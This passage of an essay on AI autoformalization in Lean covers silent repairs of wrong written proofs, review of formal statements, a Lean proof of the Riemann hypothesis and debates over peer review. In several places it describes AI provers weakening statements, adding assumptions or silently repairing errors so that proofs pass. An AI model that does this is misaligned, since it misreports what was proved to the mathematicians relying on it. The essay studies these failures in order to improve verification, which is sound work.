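The mathematical literature already contains many mistakes. Michael Rozynski raised this in a comment on Castillo-Ramirez's article and worried that models trained on such material would overlook errors. Daniel Tan replied that much of a model's later training corrects them, with the help of automated checkers and human verifiers. If Tan is right, a few more wrong proofs in a huge training set might make little difference.

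Wrong proofs could do more harm if a company used a successful Lean check to select its training data. The method of Zhou and colleagues, for example, accepts a written solution when its formal version passes. If someone built a training set this way, the wrong proof of the cubic theorem could enter it labelled as correct. The damage might be worse in a set that pairs written proofs with Lean proofs. Some pairs would match a wrong argument with a correct Lean proof without noting the change, and a model trained on them to translate could learn to repair errors silently. Researchers could test this by training one model on all the pairs and another on the same set without the silently repaired ones.

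### Does it matter if the theorem is true?

One could object that a wrong proof of a true theorem does no harm. Later papers often use only the theorem's statement, and those papers are safe if Lean has proved it. Mathematicians also tolerate errors that they think they could repair. Tanswell and Berg quote a definition of a "fixable" proof as one whose errors experts could easily correct without substantial new mathematics. Their example is the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. Even the people who worked on it believe that it contains many errors, but they expect all of them to be small.

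A formal proof partly supports this attitude, since it shows that at least one correct proof exists. It doesn't show that the written proof can be fixed, because the translator may have replaced the written argument with another. Even an easily fixed error can mislead a reader who wants more than the theorem.

The cubic example is enough to show this. Suppose that a student trusts the written proof and uses its wrong factorization, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, to integrate $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ from $-1$ to $1$. The result is

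$$\int_{-1}^{1} (x-1)(x+1)^2\,dx = -\tfrac{4}{3},$$

but the correct answer is $+\tfrac{4}{3}$. The theorem itself would have warned the student, since a function that is never negative on this interval cannot have a negative integral there. In a research paper the contradiction might be much harder to notice.

Copying the method of a faulty proof is just as risky, even when the theorem is true. The written proof concludes that the product is nonnegative from the claim that both factors are nonnegative for $x \ge -1$. Someone could apply the same argument to $q(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$, for which this factorization is correct, and "prove" that $q(x) \ge 0$ for all $x \ge -1$. This is false, since $q(0) = -1$.

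On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration arguing that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. The full text appears in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A solution to a famous problem normally goes through years of talks, discussion and simplification, and ideally ends up in a textbook that students can follow. The signatories, who include Scholze and Viazovska, complain that AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, with no time for a proper write-up or for isolating the new ideas. By September 18 the declaration had over 7,000 signatures.

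Bastounis and colleagues quote a warning from the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which preceded the medalists' statement, that automated techniques can produce unreliable arguments that look correct, and that the difficulty with formalizations lies in translating between code and human mathematics. The medalists don't discuss formal proofs or errors in written ones, but Bastounis and colleagues apply their point to autoformalization. If mathematicians study a proof for its ideas, then accepting a wrong written proof on the strength of a different Lean proof would leave them misunderstanding why a true theorem holds.

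In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs. He writes that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this isn't necessarily a flaw. This is a reasonable answer to the declaration, but a wrong written proof can still do harm, because those mathematicians will mostly start from the paper. Few of them will want to work from hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean.

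## Independent review of statements, definitions and repairs

After a kernel accepts a formal proof, people still have to read the formal statement, because if it is wrong, the code proves a different theorem. Next, they read the definitions it uses, starting with any new ones. Anyone who wants to rely on the paper's argument as well as its theorem must then find where the formal proof departs from that argument, which usually takes the longest.

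### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's November post on the Xena Project blog lists four questions to ask about a Lean project, especially one written by AI, before calling its theorem correct.

1. Does the Lean statement match the written one? A person has to read both.
2. Does the code compile? Anyone with a large enough computer can find out.
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? Comparator and the axiom list help to answer this.
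4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? Independent kernels help to rule this out.

Even the second question can take some effort to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, in case it deleted his files, and ran out of memory trying to compile it. He said that he could make no claims about the work until he saw the code compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. Small projects can also fail to compile. Artificial Wasteland found that two of its 26 files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and only one of its 25 sets of instructions named the version to use.

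Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favor:

- Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
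- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Volunteers had written a file that imports only mathlib and isolates the statement. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.
- Several kernels had accepted the exported proof, including con-leche and con-ron.

### The cost of reading a statement

Buzzard thinks a Lean expert can usually answer the first question easily. His faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is two lines long, and a mathematician who knows Lean would see that it allows zero. But some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The last column of this table assumes a reading speed of one line a minute, which is a guess.

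| Statement | Lean code to read on top of mathlib | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2 lines | 2 minutes |
| Riemann hypothesis and its generalizations | about 20 lines | 20 minutes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines | 93 hours |
| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 lines | over 166 hours |

The time a review takes depends mostly on what mathlib already contains. Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof of 13 million lines, but its statement needs only addition and powers. The Hodge conjecture has no known proof, and its statement is long because mathlib lacks some of the geometry it mentions, such as the cycle class map. A reader can skip any proofs among those 10,000 lines, so the time in the table may be too high, but few people will volunteer for two or more weeks of such reading.

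Short statements need care as well. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which equals $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \cdots$ when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1 and extends to every complex number except 1. The hypothesis is that, apart from the known zeros at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, every zero of this function has real part $1/2$. In Lean, the statement looks roughly like this:

```lean
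import Mathlib

def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The last line states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number $s$, and $s$ is neither one of the known zeros nor 1, then the real part of $s$ is $1/2$.

The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes a point where the zeta function has no value but Lean must still return one. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts how Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this default value, which nobody had chosen. If it had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to number theory. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about $-0.98$, so the early version was safe, though the current version still excludes 1.

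Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet $L$-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. His formal statements of it came with his release, so they had not had years of scrutiny. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests them by removing one clause at a time to see what each had excluded. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Replacing `<` with `≤` to include real part 0 would make them false, because some of these functions have zeros there, and a reader could easily miss the difference.

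Another way to test a statement is to derive something more familiar from it. Fukui describes how the mathematician Andrew Sutherland used separate formal proofs to connect Alpöge's theorem to inequalities that do not mention zeros at all. One of them, due to Lagarias, is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis:

$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n}\ln H_n \quad\text{for every } n \ge 1,$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of $n$ and $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1n$. For $n = 6$ the left side is $1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12$ and the right side is about $12.83$. Somebody who has no idea how mathlib defines the zeta function can still read this inequality and try it on a few numbers. If the formal hypothesis had been trivially true, it would have been no help in proving the inequality.

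The people who rely most on Lean often find its statements hardest to read. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, observed that outsiders had begun to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct, and that mathematicians found it valuable for work outside their own expertise. Many of them let an AI system write the code because they don't know Lean well. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, point out that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. They taught their colleagues with a game in which a language model produces two Lean versions of a theorem, one taken from mathlib and one with a subtle mistake, and the players have to work out which is which.

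### Who writes the statement, and when

When the system that writes the proof also writes the statement, it can make the theorem easier to prove, on purpose or by accident. A statement written by somebody else prevents this, because Comparator will report a difference if the prover adds an assumption, weakens the conclusion or redefines a symbol. Fukui calls the people who wrote mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis the "effective referees" of Alpöge's theorem, although they wrote it years before he proved the theorem.

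But people who have no stake in the proof also make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from this leading journal by hand. Three rounds of AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, all of which had passed human review. The researchers confirmed and fixed the mistakes before releasing the dataset.

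In another seven cases the translation was accurate, but the printed theorem was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A faithful translation of such a theorem cannot be proved, so someone has to decide what the author meant.

Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean, has a similar record. By October 2 it contained 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. These fixes show that a public statement can still be wrong, but they don't give an error rate, since one statement can need several fixes. Fukui would like a registry like this to supply the official statement of each famous problem, for anyone to attack. The statements would need a lot of review first, particularly because nobody can test the statement of an open problem by proving it.

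Armstrong's instructions for formalizing research papers put the author's review before the proof. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* describes how the author approves a small set of key statements, which the system then freezes. If one is wrong, the system must replace it and ask for approval again. Every assumption in the code must come from the paper being formalized, be needed to set up the types, or be a correction that the author has approved. Under these rules, a system could not do what Paper2Lean did when it added an assumption to complete a proof.

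The inverse-problems project instead reviewed its statements after the agents had proved them, which saved the researchers from reading statements that the agents later changed or discarded. But an agent may weaken a statement while trying to prove it, and other results may then build on the weak version. In that project most results form short chains, so a weakened statement affects only a few others. In a research paper, where dozens of lemmas can lead up to one theorem, it seems safer to approve the main statements first.

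### Showing the author each repair

Even when a formal statement has been approved, its formal proof can silently correct an error in the paper. *PaperFormalizer* tries to find such corrections by reviewing the written paper before it produces any Lean code. One agent checks whether each statement has a single sensible reading, whether it is true and whether the written proof establishes it. The agent may call a result wrong only if it has a counterexample that fits the paper's setting. A second agent then proposes a small repair, and a third checks it.

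The system makes a repair that would substantially change a main result only if the author accepts it. The author can also decline the repair or ask for a different one. The system makes smaller repairs without approval, but shows the original text in red and the new text in blue. At the end, it produces a revised paper and a report that lists every repair, added condition and choice of interpretation.

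The developers tried this on a paper of their own about the effect of a treatment under extreme conditions. Proposition 3.3 of the paper gives a formula for the average effect when a random disturbance is very large. The reviewing agent found a counterexample, which goes roughly like this:

1. Half of a group of people, chosen at random, receive the treatment. Let $W$ be the size of the disturbance, with $P(W > w) = w^{-3}$ for $w \ge 1$.
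2. A treated person's outcome is $W$. An untreated person's outcome is $0$, but with treatment it would have been $T(W) = (1 - W^{-3})^{-1/3}$.
3. $T(W)$ has the same distribution as $W$, so the two halves look alike overall, as the paper assumes. But $T(W)$ is close to $1$ when $W$ is large.
4. Among people whose disturbance exceeds a high threshold $t$, the treated half have an average outcome of $1.5t$. With treatment the other half would have had an outcome of only about $1$.
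5. The average effect is therefore about $0.75t$. The printed formula gives $1.5t$, because it uses only the outcomes of people who received the treatment.

The authors kept the formula but added four conditions, one of which is that the two groups must also be comparable on average once the disturbance is known. These conditions make the theorem weaker, so people who use it need to know about them. If an AI system had added them only in the Lean code, people could have gone on applying the printed formula in cases where it is off by a factor of two.

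Five of the seven results in that paper turned out to be false as printed. In a second paper by the developers, 15 of 29 results needed some revision, and two, neither a main result, could not be repaired. In a third, Lean accepted proofs of all twelve results as printed. These trials show that the system can find serious mistakes that authors have missed, but nobody had an independent list of the errors in those papers, so the number it missed is unknown.

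PaperFormalizer also links each formal statement to the written one, and each assumption in the Lean theorem to the sentence it comes from. It labels anything that isn't in the paper, which makes extra assumptions easy to spot. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an experimental collection of AI translations, shows written and formal statements side by side and lets readers click through to the definitions. Its home page warns that people still need to check that the two match.

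These links connect only statements, not proof steps. If the agent that reads the written proof overlooks a wrong step, the agents that write the Lean proof can work around it, and the links will look correct. Somebody has to compare the arguments in the two proofs to expose that kind of repair.

Two days after Anthropic announced its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Justin Asher attempted part of this comparison in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026). One AI agent compared selected passages of the original papers with the code, and another challenged the first agent's findings. The formal proof follows the classical strategy in outline, but some of its intermediate theorems cover only Frey curves, the special curves that the proof needs, and others use different definitions from the papers. Asher found no mathematical error in the literature or the code among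 these differences. Still, a mathematician who needs one of the general theorems can't assume that Lean has checked it just because it appears in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A published list of repairs would often be short enough to read. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' written proofs with Lean, experts examined 137 proofs and found wrong steps in 57 of them, often only one or a few per proof. Research papers are much longer, but many of them probably also have few wrong steps, since a paper with mistakes on every page would be unlikely to end with a correct theorem.

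### Does the written proof still need a referee?

Experts quickly caught the mistakes in Meta's translated textbooks, but Bastounis and colleagues expect mistranslations to become extremely hard to catch as formal proofs grow longer and more numerous. Their argument implies that a written proof needs ordinary peer review even when it comes with Lean code.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union and signed by more than 4,400 people, takes a similar position. It holds human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments, including any obtained with automated tools. It asks mathematical organizations to insist on publication in peer-reviewed venues and suggests further safeguards for AI-generated results, such as a human description of the central argument, formal verification where appropriate,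 or outside review before submission. A human description would help catch silent repairs only if its author had compared it with the code.

Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommend, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice" and that subject experts guide the construction of formal libraries. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are sympathetic to formalizing mathematics on a huge scale, but warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

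Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts that believing a result after only hearing that Lean accepted its proof is like an appeal to authority. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists until the argument compels belief. Lean automates the skeptic's part, so the reader has not raised any objections or heard any answers. Friedman is right, although believing a referee's report is also an appeal to authority, and an ordinary reader can rerun a Lean check but can't repeat a referee's reading.

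Hales cares instead that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. For that purpose, a formal proof of the right statement is better than a referee's opinion. After years of work, the referees of his written proof of the Kepler conjecture reported that they were only 99% certain and could not check all the computations. He and his colleagues later settled the matter with a formal proof.

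Plenty of other evidence shows that referees miss errors. Fukui's history of peer review cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed, and interviews in which editors of leading journals said that they judge a paper's importance first and that the later check never guarantees correctness. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. He concluded that readers don't check hard technical arguments in detail when they trust the author, and spent his last years on foundations for machine-checked mathematics. The mistakes that Castillo-Ramirez confirmed in published papers also suggest that referees miss errors.

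AI reviewers can catch some of what people miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that referees papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. Much as in the cubic example, each paper's text was faulty but its main conclusions survived revision, so a Lean proof of those conclusions would not have revealed the mistakes.

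But one AI review that finds no errors isn't enough either. In another case in the same notes, GPT-6 Pro repaired a manuscript after OSVerify had found a major error, and ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong in three further reviews. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

Authors have started to use such tools before they publish. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger compares errors in two groups of papers on the arXiv, a website where mathematicians post papers before peer review. Among 656 papers from before August 2026, about 6% had an error that required reworking a central claim. Among 137 papers from August and September, only two did, or about 1.5%. With so few cases, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the share of papers with no counterexample also rose, from 36% to 61%. More AI checking by authors would explain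 these changes, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works on mathematics in his own time, goes furthest toward replacing referees. He argues that a kernel should take over checking correctness for famous problems with an agreed formal statement. Referees would then concentrate on what the statement should be and on explaining the proof. He limits this to problems that people can state in advance, which he admits excludes most mathematics.

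Fukui's own experience supports part of the argument. He had submitted a paper claiming that no $3 \times 3$ magic square has nine different square numbers as its entries. A reviewer judged that the proof almost certainly contained a mistake, declined to look for it, and advised him to formalize the proof in Lean with the help of AI. The formalization stalled at a step where the paper had shown only that a polynomial was not the square of another polynomial. The proof needed the polynomial never to take a square value, which does not follow. For example, $t^2 + 1$ is not the square of a polynomial, but it equals 1, a square, at $t = 0$. Fukui wrote the missing claim into the Lean theorem as an explicit assumption, so anyone can now see what remains to be proved. A silent repair was unlikely because no correct proof of the claim was available.

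The main opposing argument comes from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that people come to trust a theorem through a social process. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this to OpenAI's October release. They call the 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution" because mathematicians have too little attention to examine so many results properly. This is a good argument against treating the written papers as established on the day they appear. It is a weaker argument against formal proof, since people can use a trustworthy check of the theorem to decide which manuscripts deserve their attention.

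The Riemann hypothesis also shows that formal proofs can have a social process of their own, as Pollack predicted. People compiled Alpöge's code, compared its statement with mathlib's and discussed the results in public without needing to understand why the theorem is true. According to Fukui, Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and released only Lean because he thought it inappropriate to post an enormous, unreadable document.

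Alpöge made the Lean code the primary record and published no written proof, so silent repairs to a written proof were not a concern. But translating the code into ordinary language to explain it can introduce mistakes that were never in the code. The first explanations appeared within days. One was a 265-page guide that leaves thirteen of the assumptions behind its central inequality unproved, and another was a section-by-section reading by AI agents that no person had yet refereed. On November 24, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open collaboration to write a human-readable proof, which will need referees even though the theorem no longer does.
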